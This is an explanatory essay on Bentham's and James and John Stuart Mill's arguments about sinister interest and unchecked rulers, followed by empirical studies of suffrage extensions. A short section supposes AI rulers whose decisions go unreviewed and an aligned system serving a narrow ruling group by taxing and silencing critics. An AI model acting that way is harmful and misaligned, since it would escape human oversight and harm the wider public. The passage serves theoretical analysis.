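# Sinister Interest and AI Rulers: Bentham's and Mill's Case Against Exclusive Power

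## What is a sinister interest?

A sinister interest is an interest of those in power that conflicts with the general good. The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) brought the phrase into political theory in the early 1800s. Bentham founded modern utilitarianism, the doctrine that laws and actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness, counting everyone's happiness equally. He had spent nearly thirty years designing better laws and institutions on that principle, and he wanted to know why governments did not adopt them. He concluded that the people who could reform the system were profiting from its faults. His friend James Mill (1773–1836) developed this idea into a general proof that nobody can safely trust an unchecked ruler. James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), kept the conclusion but changed much of the reasoning.

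All three men assumed that rulers would be human. Whether their argument also applies to an AI depends on which of its premises are about human nature and which are about power over others, whoever holds it.

### Interest, partial and universal

For Bentham, something is in a person's interest when it adds to their total pleasure or reduces their total pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he held that the word "interest" names no object in the world and makes sense only if it can be translated into pleasures and pains that particular people feel or expect. He treated "community" the same way. A community is the individuals in it, and its interest is the sum of theirs.

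People act on the pleasures and pains they expect, so a legislator who attaches a penalty to an act changes what it is in a person's interest to do. In much of his later political work, Bentham tried to design public offices so that officials would do best for themselves by serving the public.

Bentham treated self-interest as an assumption for designing institutions, though he did not believe that everybody is selfish. He saw that the claim "people always follow their interest" is false if it means that they always act selfishly (he liked to cite his own philanthropy), and empty if it means only that they act on whatever motive is strongest. In the *Constitutional Code* of 1830 he wrote that the assumption of self-interest would be good enough for politics even if it held in only a bare majority of cases. This premise is modest, and it is sensible because the people who write a constitution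 cannot know which of its future officials will be generous.

The universal interest is the interest of all members of the community, each counted equally. Few acts of government serve it purely, by benefiting everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives national defence and basic protections of person and property as the likely candidates. Most other policies burden some people to benefit others, so Bentham's legislator has to weigh the pains against the pleasures and keep the sacrifice as small as the benefit allows.

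A partial interest is the interest of one section of the community, such as a profession or a family, and there is nothing wrong with having one. In manuscripts of August 1804, which Schofield (2006) uses in *Utility and Democracy* to reconstruct the history of the idea, Bentham wrote that a group's interest becomes a sinister end when the group's happiness can grow only at the expense of a greater amount of happiness in the rest of the community. He applied this test to the lawyers whose incomes he proposed to cut. He conceded that reform would make victims of them, but reckoned that for every lawyer's family that lost income, twenty other families would escape ruin, each with an equal right to sympathy.

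The same people can have both kinds of interest. Lawyers profited from delay and confusion, but they also wanted their court to be known for justice, because a good reputation brought in business. A judge's surest way to appear just was to rule justly, at least where the public could watch him. To that extent, lawyers' private interests matched everyone else's, and Bentham expected lawyers to behave accordingly.

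Bentham used "sinister" to express disapproval, without implying malice. In a note of 1811, he explained that English speakers attach the word to "interest" as they attach "bad" to "motive". He wrote that telling a body of men that they ought not to pursue an interest they are certain to pursue would change nothing. He thought groups were worse than individuals in this respect, because a man on his own feels shame before the public, while a member of a profession cares more about the good opinion of his colleagues, who share his interest and approve of his defending it.

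### From lawyers to the ruling few

Schofield dates the emergence of the idea to around 1804 and suggests, as a plausible conjecture, that it was connected with the failure of Bentham's prison scheme. In the 1790s Bentham tried to build the panopticon, a circular prison where a hidden warden could watch every inmate. Parliament authorised the building in 1794, but the first three sites fell through. Earl Spencer, who held the lease on land at Battersea Rise, did not want it to lose value. Landholders near Woolwich objected to the second site, and the Grosvenor family, whose house stood close to Tothill Fields, objected to the third. In November 1797 Bentham complained in his notes that no Act of Parliament or minister's promise could stand against "sinister influence". Two years later he bought land at Millbank, though he always thought the plot too small, and by the summer of 1803 he knew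 that the government would not go ahead.

That same year he began a long study of the law of evidence. He was puzzled that English law punished an outside witness who gave false evidence but let the parties to a lawsuit make false statements freely. These rules looked absurd as a way to find the truth, but in a manuscript of 18 February 1804 Bentham proposed that lawyers profited from both. Prosecuting a lying witness made work for them, and a party who lied prolonged the suit, which made more work for the lawyers on both sides.

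This explanation was new for Bentham. In his first book, *A Fragment on Government* (1776), he had already called English lawyers spineless, deaf to reason and alert to the whisper of interest, but he had put most of the blame on muddled thinking and deference to authority. A reformer can hope to cure ignorance by explaining things clearly. In *Scotch Reform* (1808), Bentham wrote that he had once ascribed the rules of evidence to "primeval blindness and imbecility" but had since come to see in them a great deal of "sharp-sighted artifice". Judges had built up the procedure over centuries and lived partly on fees from litigants, so clear explanation would not persuade them to dismantle it.

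"Artifice" suggests deliberate fraud, and Bentham often wrote as though he meant that, as when he compared lawyers and their clients to wolves and sheep. But he also described a less conscious bias. In *Scotch Reform*, he wrote that lawyers' interest in injustice had warped their understanding until they tended "to mistake for justice the injustice by which they profit". He called this interest-begotten prejudice, a belief that a person holds because it benefits them, without realizing that this is why.

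Schofield's account of the 1804 manuscripts shows how such a prejudice could sustain itself. Judges lay down rules that suit the profession, and from then on the prejudice can persist without anyone lying. Lawyers learn the rules in training and come to judge whether a decision is just by whether it follows them. The public, which finds the law unintelligible, takes its opinions from the lawyers. A decision that follows the rules then looks just to nearly everyone, including the judge who makes it. England chose its senior judges from practising advocates, so by the time a man could change the rules, he had already spent a career absorbing them.

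Honest people are therefore no remedy, because an upright judge with an interest-begotten prejudice will do what a crooked one does, with a clear conscience. This also makes the charge hard to answer, since a person with such a prejudice would sincerely deny it. Bentham was open to the charge himself, because he had meant to run the panopticon as a private contractor. The concept is safest when used as he used it in reasoning about institutions, to examine how an arrangement pushes people to act, which does not require deciding whether they are sincere.

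Until 1808 Bentham thought that lawyers were duping Parliament. He changed his mind in the first half of 1809, while writing *The Elements of the Art of Packing*, a book about juries in trials for political libel. He had discovered that a pool of regular "special jurymen" heard these cases for a guinea a trial, and that a juror who displeased the judge could expect no further fees. Convictions suited the judges, but also ministers, admirals and tax officials, because every department had abuses to hide that a free press could expose. The legal and political establishments therefore shared a sinister interest. Bentham began writing about parliamentary reform in June 1809.

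In *Plan of Parliamentary Reform* (1817), Bentham set the "ruling few" against the "subject many". The king wanted as much money, power and honour as he could get. He needed Parliament to vote him the money, and the aristocrats who dominated Parliament wanted a share. He bought their votes with overpaid offices, pensions and peerages, and together they made everyone else pay. Bentham called the king the "Corruptor-General" and the partnership "Corruptor-General & Co.", but his printer feared prosecution and printed only the initials.

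Rulers who need a prosperous people have reason to look after them, but only as far as this benefits the ruler. Bentham accepted that king and people had some interest in common, but he compared it to the interest a slaveholder has in common with his slaves, or a mail-coach contractor with his horses. The owner feeds them for as long as they can work, yet he often works them to death.

In an 1823 passage that Liberty Fund reprints in *Jeremy Bentham on how the interests of the many are sacrificed to the few*, Bentham argued that everyone is inclined to put themselves first. The ruling statesman differs in having enough power to act on that inclination. On this view, rulers are no worse than other people, who would do the same in their place.

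### James Mill's deduction

James Mill's *Government*, an 1820 essay for a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, starts from that thought. Mill tried to prove from a few propositions about human beings that any unchecked ruler will abuse his power.

1. Every person seeks pleasure and avoids pain. Nature does not supply enough of the things people want, and most of those things cost labour.
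2. Anyone who lacks something therefore has a reason to take it from somebody weaker. People protect themselves by combining and giving a small number of men the power to defend them all. This is government.
3. Those few are people too. They now have the strength to take what they like from the rest, and they have the same reason to do so that everyone had before. Whatever made government necessary also makes it necessary to restrain the governors.

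The third step is central to the essay. Mill remarked that calling a man a king does not change his nature. Anyone who denies this step has to suppose that people will leave their weaker neighbours alone voluntarily, in which case there was no need for a government.

Mill then took up an objection that he associated with Thomas Hobbes and the eighteenth-century French economists. A few rulers can consume only so much, and once satisfied they might protect everyone else's enjoyment of the rest. By this reasoning, a single absolute monarch would be the cheapest government. Mill replied that the objection omits the reason people want power. A person gets almost everything he wants through the actions of other people. Power assures him that they will act as he wills, so it helps him towards any end he may have, and he will always want more of it. There is no limit to how many people he would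 like to command or how exactly he would like them to obey. Since he secures obedience partly by handing out good things, he never has enough of those either.

Mill then argued that rulers can obtain obedience by reward or by pain, and that pain is much the stronger of the two. A ruler who wants exact obedience will therefore want unlimited power to hurt people, and because terror works only if punishment reliably follows disobedience, he will have to use that power constantly. Mill's evidence was the conduct of English slaveholders in the West Indies. He considered these gentlemen as good a sample of civilised humanity as he could think of, yet they had treated the people they enslaved with a cruelty that horrified their countrymen at home. He could find no motive in them that other holders of power lack.

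The example shows that respectable people do terrible things to those who cannot resist them. It is much weaker evidence that every king would do the same, because the slaveholders legally owned their victims and lived by forced labour. Mill acknowledged that history, viewed from the outside, does not clearly settle the question. Nero and Caligula were absolute rulers, but so was the king of Denmark, whose subjects, by Mill's own account, were as well governed as any people in Europe. He answered the Danish case by turning from the surface of history to the "springs within", that is, to the deduction. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked the essay in 1829 for deriving politics from a few axioms about human nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his criticism among the things that led John Stuart Mill to revise what he had learned from his father.

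Much of James Mill's deduction survives if one replaces his premise with Bentham's, that rulers often abuse unchecked power and nobody can tell in advance which rulers won't. On that premise, a people that hands over unchecked power is gambling, and Denmark was lucky. Bentham's premise does not show that unchecked power leads to a reign of terror, but the case for restraining rulers does not depend on that conclusion.

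James Mill also argued that a mixed government of king, nobles and people offers no safety, because any two can combine to overpower the third, and the king and nobles have every reason to combine against the people. In his view, only the community as a whole can have no sinister interest, since it would have to desire its own misery, though it can still be mistaken about its own good. Because the community is too large to govern directly, it must appoint representatives itself and restrain them. Mill warned, in a passage that Liberty Fund excerpts, that if one man chose the representatives, he would choose people who served his own sinister interest.

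### What a king gains by misrule

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill adopted what he called Bentham's "useful phrase" and defined sinister interests as those "conflicting more or less with the general good of the community". He listed what a king or a ruling aristocracy stands to gain by governing badly, whereas his father, James Mill, had deduced that rulers have a boundless appetite for power.

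Governments have an interest in taxing heavily, while the community's interest is to pay no more than good government costs. Rulers also have an interest in holding unlimited power and having everyone conform completely to their wishes, while the people's interest is to live under as little control as the proper purposes of government allow. Rulers want to hear no criticism that might threaten their position or restrict what they can do, but the people want to be free to criticise every official and every public act. A ruling class also gains by giving itself unjust privileges. Some bring in money at the people's expense, and others only raise their holders above everyone else, which Mill observed is the same as pushing everyone else down.

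The last item depends on the others, because misrule gives rulers new reasons for misrule. A people governed in this way will probably be discontented, and therefore dangerous to its rulers. The rulers then have an interest in keeping their subjects ignorant, stirring up quarrels among them, and even preventing them from growing too prosperous, a policy for which Mill cited Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of Louis XIII of France. Only a strong enough fear of resistance gives such rulers an opposing interest.

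Mill added that power changes the person who holds it. People who are flattered and obeyed come to rate their own interest at a hundred times anyone else's, and they lose the habit of looking ahead even to consequences that will hurt them. In the theory of his father, James Mill, power lets a man satisfy desires he already has, but the younger Mill thought that it enlarged them.

Mill also rejected the claim that a self-governing community can have no sinister interest. In practice "the community" means the majority, which can have interests of its own. He asked readers to imagine a white majority and a black minority, or a similar division between Catholics and Protestants or English and Irish, and to consider whether the minority could count on equal justice. He used the word "class" for any set of people whose direct and apparent interest (what they take their interest to be) leads them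 to favour the same bad measures. Kings and nobles are classes, and so are manual labourers once they have the votes to govern alone. Interest-begotten prejudice affects them as it did Bentham's lawyers. Mill thought very few people could resist a plausible argument that what benefited their own class was just.

### AI rulers and alignment

Mill's definition of a class does not require its members to be human, though he had no reason to consider any other kind. An AI ruler is an AI system that makes binding decisions for a population without people routinely reviewing or reversing them. Full AI rule is hypothetical. An official who uses an AI system to draft a budget or sort benefit claims still governs, as long as he checks the results and can overturn them. If he approves whatever the system produces without checking it, the arrangement has moved partway towards AI rule, regardless of how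 the law describes it.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims that its designers or users intend, whoever they are. Designers and users are only part of the community, and their interest may be as partial as that of the lawyers Bentham criticized. A system perfectly aligned with Corruptor-General & Co. would collect the taxes and silence the critics more efficiently than any human civil service, even if it had no interest of its own in doing so.

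## Why did Mill expect even well-meaning rulers to neglect the excluded?

In March 1829, the *Edinburgh Review* published Macaulay's attack on James Mill's essay *Government*. It helped convince Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, that his father had tried to prove too much from too few premises. By 1861, the younger Mill had a different argument against exclusive power. He accepted that rulers may be kind and conscientious, but still concluded that people with no share in power cannot rely on them.

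### Macaulay's attack

James Mill claimed to prove from human nature that an unchecked ruler will leave his subjects a bare subsistence and keep them in constant terror. Macaulay, in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*, replied that hundreds of absolute princes had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries, and asked whether the description fitted a tenth of them, or even one. Denmark's absolute king governed his subjects well, and James Mill took this as a reason to argue from human nature instead of from history. Macaulay thought the example refuted the theory, since a theory that implies every absolute monarchy produces misery is wrong if one of them does not.

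Macaulay blamed James Mill's error on an ambiguity that Bentham had noticed in the claim that people follow their interest. The claim can mean simply that people do what they want to do. That is true of a man who risks his life to save an enemy as well as of a miser, so nobody can use it to predict how a king will behave. The claim can also mean that people want only what they can get by robbing and oppressing others, which would support Mill's predictions but is false. Macaulay accused Mill of getting readers to accept the claim in the first sense and then reasoning from it in the second.

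People also want others to think well of them. James Mill had written in an essay on jurisprudence that the bad opinion of one's neighbours can cause more pain than almost anything else. Macaulay turned this into a mock proof that no ruler will ever hurt his people, since rulers avoid pain, the people's hatred pains them, and people hate whatever hurts them. His point was that James Mill had looked "only at one-half of human nature", and that anyone who looked only at the other half could prove the opposite by the same method. Weighing the good motives against the bad would not settle the question either, because both kinds can lead to good or bad government. Macaulay suspected that the Prussian king had freed trade to enrich himself, while love of applause had drawn other kings into pointless wars.

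The *Westminster Review*, the Benthamites' journal, published a defence of James Mill that Macaulay took to be Bentham's own work. Its author denied that the king of Denmark was a despot. The Danish people had given him his power by backing him against the nobles, and they could turn on him as soon as he behaved like Caligula. Macaulay thought this at least partly true, but he noted that it contradicted James Mill, who had argued that kings and nobles always combine against the people. The defence does preserve one idea from James Mill's deduction, that a ruler's conduct depends on who can punish him for misrule. But it also makes that idea hard to test, since a defender can attribute any king's good behaviour to a hidden fear of revolt.

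### How John Stuart Mill rebuilt the argument

James Mill badly wanted to answer Macaulay. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2014) reports that he failed to persuade his friend Etienne Dumont to do it, then found an opening in a book by Sir James Mackintosh, who had openly borrowed Macaulay's criticisms. John Stuart Mill was unhappy with his father's response. He later recalled that his father had treated Macaulay's review as an attack on reason itself, when he should have said that he was arguing for parliamentary reform and had never meant to write a science of politics.

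In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill argued that his father's school had gone wrong by modelling politics on geometry. In geometry, one truth about a triangle cannot cancel out another. In mechanics, several forces can act on a body at once and cancel each other out, so calculating from one force alone gives the wrong answer. Mill thought that politics was like mechanics, and that the Benthamites had calculated from private interest alone. But he also rejected Macaulay's method of collecting facts and generalising from them, because he believed that too many causes act on a society at once for it to work.

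Mill first narrowed the Benthamites' premise that rulers act from self-interest. Constitutions deal with a succession of kings or with whole assemblies, so the Benthamites needed to claim only that most rulers follow their private interest in most of what they do, which an occasional generous king does not refute. But Mill thought that even this version left out a great deal. Rulers pick up habits of feeling and thinking from their community, and especially from their own class, and they follow maxims handed down by their predecessors even when doing so is against their own interest.

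Mill also rejected the claim that only accountability can give rulers an interest in common with the people. Medieval kings and their subjects both wanted an end to anarchy. Under Elizabeth I, he thought, the monarch and the majority probably felt more united than a people and an accountable government usually do. He still held that no modern European nation could do without constitutional checks, because selfish interest, though it does not explain everything rulers do, is the main thing those checks are meant to guard against.

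In 1843 Mill argued that selfishness does not explain everything rulers do, because the habits of thought they share with their class also influence them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he used much the same observation as a reason to distrust rulers. A ruler who sees the world as employers do may neglect labourers without gaining anything by it.

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill said that he did not believe in universal selfishness. He teased conservatives who complained that democrats took too low a view of human nature, since the same people dismissed communism on the ground that most men put themselves first. Mill argued that when the excluded have nobody of their own to defend them, their interest is "always in danger of being overlooked", even if the ruling class does not "knowingly and deliberately sacrifice" them. His argument did not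 require even the assumption that most people put themselves first.

Macaulay's objections do little to weaken this argument. A prince who wants his people's love can still overlook some of them, and one well-governed kingdom does not refute a claim about risk. Mill's argument is harder to refute because he claimed less than his father had. James Mill had predicted plunder and terror with certainty, whereas his son predicted only a constant risk of neglect.

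### Corruption, attention and perspective

Mill gave three reasons for expecting this neglect, but they appear in different chapters and he never listed them together. They are worth separating, because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

One reason is the corrupting effect of power, which Mill described in the sixth chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*. Rulers whom everyone worships "become worshippers of themselves". He thought it absurd to predict how a man will behave on a throne from how he behaves in private life, because everyone at court indulges the bad traits that the people around him used to keep in check. If that is right, choosing a good man to rule is not much of a safeguard, because the office may change him.

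Mill also did not expect anyone to argue rulers out of this neglect. A king would probably be better off ruling justly over a prosperous and spirited people, but people act on what they believe is in their interest. Mill compared a king who rules unjustly to a man who beats his wife. The man would be happier in a loving household, but only if he were the kind of person who could enjoy one, and telling him so will not make him that person. Mill based all this on what he called universal experience and gave no examples of good rulers whom power had spoiled.

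Mill's point about attention, from the eighth chapter, does not depend on anyone's character changing. In a passage the philosopher Finlay Malcolm quotes in *Epistocracy and Public Interests*, Mill wrote that rulers have to consider people who can vote but may choose whether to consider those who cannot. However honest they are, rulers are usually "too fully occupied with things which they must attend to" to think much about anything they can safely disregard. A minister's time is limited, and he gives it first to the people who can vote him out, which leaves none for the others.

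The third chapter adds that even when rulers consider the interest of the excluded, they see it "with very different eyes" from those of the people concerned. Extra staff and longer hours would help a minister who had never got round to a group's complaint, but not one who had read it and thought it ridiculous.

### Parliament and the strikers

Mill's example of this difference in perspective was the British Parliament of his own day, in which manual workers had no direct part. Earlier Parliaments had tried to hold wages down by law, but he thought this one willingly made sacrifices for the working classes, often in money, and was if anything too generous. He doubted that any rulers in history had more sincerely wanted to do their duty by the poor.

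Mill asked whether any member of Parliament ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". On strikes, he doubted that there was one leading member of either House who did not think the employers wholly in the right and the men's case simply absurd. He thought the workers' view was sometimes as near the truth as their employers', though he did not claim that the workers were usually right, and he said that anyone who had studied strikes knew they had a serious case. He believed members would have to argue the matter far less superficially if the classes who went on strike could make themselves heard in Parliament.

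Members had noticed strikes and held firm opinions about them, so a shortage of attention cannot explain this. Self-interest might. In the sixth chapter Mill divided society into labourers and employers of labour, and he counted the professions and people living on inherited wealth with the employers. Nearly everyone in Parliament would have belonged to the employers' side. Bentham might well have said that members believed the employers because it suited them to, which he called interest-begotten prejudice. The members' generosity is some evidence against this explanation, since it cost them money. But a class that cared about its authority might happily give to the poor and still detest strikes, because a successful strike undermines an employer's control over his workers and charity does not.

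The example is therefore good evidence that goodwill is not enough, but weaker evidence that perspective alone was to blame. Mill also cited no debates or votes to support his claim about leading members. A cleaner test would need rulers with nothing to gain from either side.

### Malcolm's Interests Argument

Malcolm is writing about epistocracy, rule by those judged most likely to make correct decisions. He wants to know what people would lose if such a system took away their votes, and he finds the answer in Mill. He sets it out as what he calls the Interests Argument:

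1. Under universal suffrage, almost every group has the right to vote.
2. A group's right to vote gives rulers a significant motive to consider that group's interests when they make decisions.
3. Universal suffrage therefore gives rulers a significant motive to consider the interests of almost every group.

Malcolm defends the second premise with what he calls the Depowering Reason. Voters can remove rulers and install new ones, so anyone who wants to gain or keep power has to cater to them. He allows that this motive can be outweighed when rulers balance one group against another, and that rulers may have other reasons to treat people well, such as kindness or a wish to look good abroad. But a ruler whom no vote can remove lacks the Depowering Reason. Malcolm's examples are the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, who receive a long education in ruling well, and Ashanti lineage heads in what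 is now Ghana, whom their kin choose for their wisdom and who normally serve for life. Both might govern admirably, but neither has to seek re-election.

One objection is that voters are bad at rewarding and punishing governments. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in 2016 that voters blame governments for things outside their control, including shark attacks, and judge the economy by the last few months before an election. A government that knows this has a motive to produce a boom just before an election, which may not be what its voters need. Malcolm accepts much of this but replies that people know the major facts of their own lives. Women knew that they lacked men's rights at work, and Germans whose towns flooded in 2002 knew whether the government had come to help.

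That reply works for grievances that people can see for themselves, but less well for slow or hidden harms, where voters may not know that anything is wrong or whom to blame. Mill's distinction between real and apparent interest helps explain this, because a vote gives rulers a motive to consider what voters think is good for them.

The Interests Argument captures one of Mill's three mechanisms, attention. Once a group has the vote, a busy minister can no longer safely ignore it.

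Malcolm's argument does not include corruption. The threat of removal should restrain a corrupted ruler only if he still thinks about the next election, and Mill believed that power weakens the habit of looking ahead. Corruption could therefore weaken the motive that Malcolm relies on.

The argument also leaves out perspective. A member of Parliament who needs workers' votes has a reason to find out why they strike, but he may still hear only their employers' account or misunderstand what the workers tell him. Mill wanted the workers' own case put in Parliament. He also wrote that a person's interests are secure only when he is "himself able, and habitually disposed to stand up for them". Malcolm treats the right to vote as enough, even for a group that stays at home on election day, because it could always turn out next time. By Mill's standard, such a group is able to stand up for its interests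 but isn't in the habit of doing so, and politicians who notice this may stop worrying about the group.

Mill did not fully follow his own argument. As Malcolm points out, he would have denied the vote to anyone who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, to people who paid no taxes, and to anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years. He would also have given extra votes to some people, such as bankers and university graduates. Mill called such exclusions an evil in themselves but accepted them to prevent greater evils, by which Malcolm presumes he meant harmful or incompetent governments. But the exclusions would have left the poorest and least educated people in the position Mill had warned about, depending on the goodwill of busy rulers who saw their lives from outside.

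### Can other people speak for the excluded?

People without a vote might still be safe if somebody who has one will defend them. James Mill relied on this idea in *Government*. He wrote that people whose interests are "involved in those of other individuals" could be denied the vote without inconvenience, and he included women because almost all had a father or husband whose interests included theirs.

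James Mill had applied different views of human nature to kings and husbands. As Macaulay pointed out, a king's interest is also bound up with his people's. Macaulay asked whether a Turk had the same interest as the girls in his harem, or an Italian the same interest as the daughter he sent to a convent. He accepted that a respectable Englishman and his wife might share an interest, but only because the man took pleasure in her happiness and cared what the neighbours thought. If such feelings are not enough to protect women, then women need votes; if they are enough, they should also give some protection to a king's subjects.

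William Thompson, an Irish socialist, and Anna Wheeler, a self-educated philosopher, had already answered James Mill in a book, *Appeal of one half of the human race* (1825). In its introductory letter, Thompson wrote that he had tried to arrange Wheeler's ideas on paper, though the catalogue entry in Duke University Libraries' *Anna Wheeler* lists only him as the author. In the book's full title, they accused men of keeping women in "political, and hence in civil and domestic, slavery". With the word "hence", they claimed that women's exclusion from politics leads to their subjection under the law and at home.

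The New York Review of Books quotes Thompson and Wheeler's description of the home as "the eternal prison-house of the wife", where she depended for money on a man who was free to go out and earn it. On their account, James Mill had told women to rely for protection on the people they most needed protection from. His own reasoning supports them, because if anyone with enough strength will take what he wants from somebody weaker, a husband with legal power over his wife is an unchecked ruler with one subject. James Mill had also said only that "almost all" women had a man to cover their interests, so even by his own account some women had nobody.

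John Stuart Mill disagreed with his father about this. In the eighth chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, he called sex as irrelevant to political rights as height or hair colour. If anything, he thought, women needed the vote more than men, because they were physically weaker and so depended more on the law. He added that even someone who believed wives should obey their husbands ought to let wives vote, since people under another person's authority need protection from its abuse. To those who said wives would only vote as their husbands told them, he replied that this would do no harm, and that a husband would at least have to talk politics with his wife.

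A more recent version of the idea relies on voters' consciences instead of family ties. Malcolm considers experiments by Timothy Feddersen and colleagues, who found in 2009 that the results of large elections lean towards the morally better option and away from what voters want for themselves. Perhaps, then, decent voters would punish a government that mistreated people who had no vote. Malcolm answers that people might vote more selfishly if some groups were excluded, and that men with votes had done little for women without them. The first answer is a guess. Mill's point about perspective is a stronger answer, although Malcolm leaves it out. Conscientious voters can punish a government for ignoring the excluded, but they still have to judge from outside what the excluded need, like the members of Parliament Mill described, who were generous to workers but thought their strikes absurd.

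Malcolm also considers immigrants, whom governments do not simply neglect even though they usually cannot vote. He argues that governments have economic and diplomatic reasons to look after immigrants, but that these reasons protect some much better than others. In the United Arab Emirates, South Asian workers have had weaker rights at work than Europeans and North Americans. He cites a 2006 Human Rights Watch report that put migrant construction workers' average pay there at about $175 a month, compared with an average income per head of $2,106. This gap cannot show what votes would have changed, since builders also earn less than average in countries where they can vote.

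Malcolm thinks one kind of proxy would work. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra has proposed a lottery before each election to choose a random sample of the public. Only they could vote, and they would have to study the choices first. If the sample mirrors the population, it will include members of every sizeable group, so a government that wants to stay in office has a reason to consider all of those groups. Unlike husbands and employers, these voters also live in much the same circumstances as the people they stand in for. Malcolm concedes that a small electorate would be easier to bribe, and that whoever prepared the study materials could slant them.

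A lottery that selects voters cannot include people who have not been born. Macaulay raised the problem of future generations against James Mill, observing that each generation can enrich itself at the expense of the next, just as an aristocracy can at the expense of the poor. John Stuart Mill held that each person is "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests", but future people cannot yet guard theirs. Macaulay suggested that the upper and middle classes were their natural representatives, since both had an interest in keeping property secure. John Stuart Mill thought that only a disinterested concern for others makes people act for a distant future, and that no sensible constitution would count on ordinary people having much of it.

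## Do governments treat people better once they can vote?

If Mill was right, a government should do more for an excluded group once that group gains the vote. Comparing countries is a poor way to test this, because a country that extends the vote is usually changing in other ways too. It may be getting richer, or its public may have grown more sympathetic to the excluded group, and either change could improve the group's treatment even without the vote. Economists have therefore looked for reforms that gave some people an effective vote sooner than others, preferably for reasons unrelated to how officials already regarded them.

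### Women's suffrage and child deaths

American women gained the vote one state at a time. Wyoming's territorial legislature acted first, in 1869, and more than half the states had given women at least some voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote nationwide in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) uses these staggered dates to test whether trends in legislators' votes, state and local government spending, and child deaths shifted in each state when its suffrage law passed.

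Legislators changed how they voted almost at once, and local spending on public health rose. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, reports Miller's finding that health-related spending rose 36% within a year and 81% after five years. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Bacteriologists had recently shown how infections spread, and the new money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about household hygiene. Deaths fell only from childhood infections that hygiene helps prevent. If the suffrage states had simply been getting richer, deaths from other causes would probably have fallen too.

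The children who survived had not gained the vote. Their fathers could already vote and presumably wanted their children to live, but fathers' votes had not produced these campaigns. James Mill thought that a man's vote could represent his family's interests. Miller's result suggests that mothers represented children better than fathers did, perhaps because the person who nurses a sick child is quicker to see dirty milk as a political problem.

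The main weakness of this evidence is that states chose when to enfranchise women. Braun and Kvasnicka (2009), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, found that states where men greatly outnumbered women, mostly in the West, enfranchised women much earlier. Male voters and legislators there risked little by letting women vote. A lasting difference between West and East would not by itself make child deaths drop in the year a law passed, but the same reform movement might have persuaded a legislature both to enfranchise women and to fund public health.

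Miller (2006) reported two checks on this in *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, a preliminary draft of the study. Child mortality did not start to shift just before the laws passed, and the effect was no different in states where the Nineteenth Amendment imposed women's suffrage. The second check is more useful, because a legislature that accepted women's suffrage only when the Constitution required it had probably not come to support women's demands on its own.

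The gains did not reach everyone equally. State-level barriers kept many Black women from voting until 1965, according to *Votes for Women*, a working paper on the economics of women's suffrage. In *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, Kose, Kuka and Shenhav found that children who grew up under women's suffrage got more schooling, with large gains among Black children and Southern white children. Earnings rose too, though not for Black people in the South.

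Politicians began catering to women after suffrage, but some of this early success was also later reversed (Morgan-Collins 2018). A likely example is the Sheppard-Towner Act of 1921, which funded health services for mothers and infants. Congress passed it before anyone knew how women would vote. The historian J. Stanley Lemons, whom Miller quotes, thought the main force behind it was "fear of being punished at the polls". Congress let the programme lapse in 1929, when it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc. If Lemons was right about the motive, politicians lost interest in the programme once they no longer feared women's votes.

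### The Voting Rights Act

Black men in the American South had a constitutional right to vote from 1870, but Southern states used literacy tests and other methods to keep them from registering. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed the tests in seven of the eleven Southern states. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of *Valuing the Vote* (2012), the Black registration rate in Mississippi was below 8% just before the Act. By 1967, the Black registration rate was above 50% in every Southern state.

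Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, asked whether state money followed the new voters. They used a method known as a triple difference, with data covering twenty years:

1. They measured how much turnout and state transfers changed in each county after the Act.
2. They compared that change in counties with larger and smaller Black populations.
3. They asked whether the gap between those counties grew more in states that had used literacy tests than in states that had not.

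The third comparison matters most because it should remove the effects of changes that occurred across the whole South. New federal programmes, or a general softening of white opinion, might have helped Black communities after 1965, but they should have helped them in both groups of states.

Turnout and state transfers both rose more in the heavily Black counties of the former literacy-test states. Cascio and Washington estimate that transfers rose roughly in proportion to turnout in presidential elections, so a county where turnout grew by 10% would receive about 10% more from the state. Southern state governments remained overwhelmingly white for years after the Voting Rights Act, so most of the officials who redirected this money were not part of the group that benefited.

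However, the transfers went to counties, and white officials who still controlled a county's schools and roads could have spent much of the extra money on white neighbourhoods. The study gives good evidence that state politicians courted places with new Black voters, but it is less informative about how much of the money reached those voters.

### Brazil's voting machines

The Brazilian case is cleaner evidence because the officials behind the reform had a different goal. Brazil already had universal suffrage and compulsory voting in the 1990s, but voting was difficult. Voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot with only written instructions, and 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998, voters in the state of São Paulo faced 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Under this system, a quarter or more of the votes in state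 legislative elections were blank or invalid.

The electoral authority wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply, so it introduced a machine with a keypad like a telephone's. The voter typed a candidate's number, saw the candidate's name and photograph, and pressed a button to confirm. If the number matched no candidate, the machine displayed a warning. Fewer votes were wasted, which the head designer later called "a surprise".

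In 1998 there were too few machines for every municipality, so the authority sent them only to those with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above this line with those just below it, which had similar incomes, schooling and populations. About 90% of the votes cast for state legislators were valid just above the line, compared with about 78% just below it. There was no such jump in 1994, when every municipality used paper, or in 2002, when they all used machines. The improvement was around 15 percentage points where illiteracy was high and 9 points where it was low, so the machines seem mainly to have helped less educated people cast valid votes.

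Fujiwara used the budgets of Brazil's 27 states to find out what these people gained. Voters in municipalities above the line switched from paper to machines in the 1998 election, and the rest switched in 2002. If the machines increased health spending, states with a larger share of voters above the line should have raised it faster than other states after the 1998 election, then more slowly after the 2002 election.

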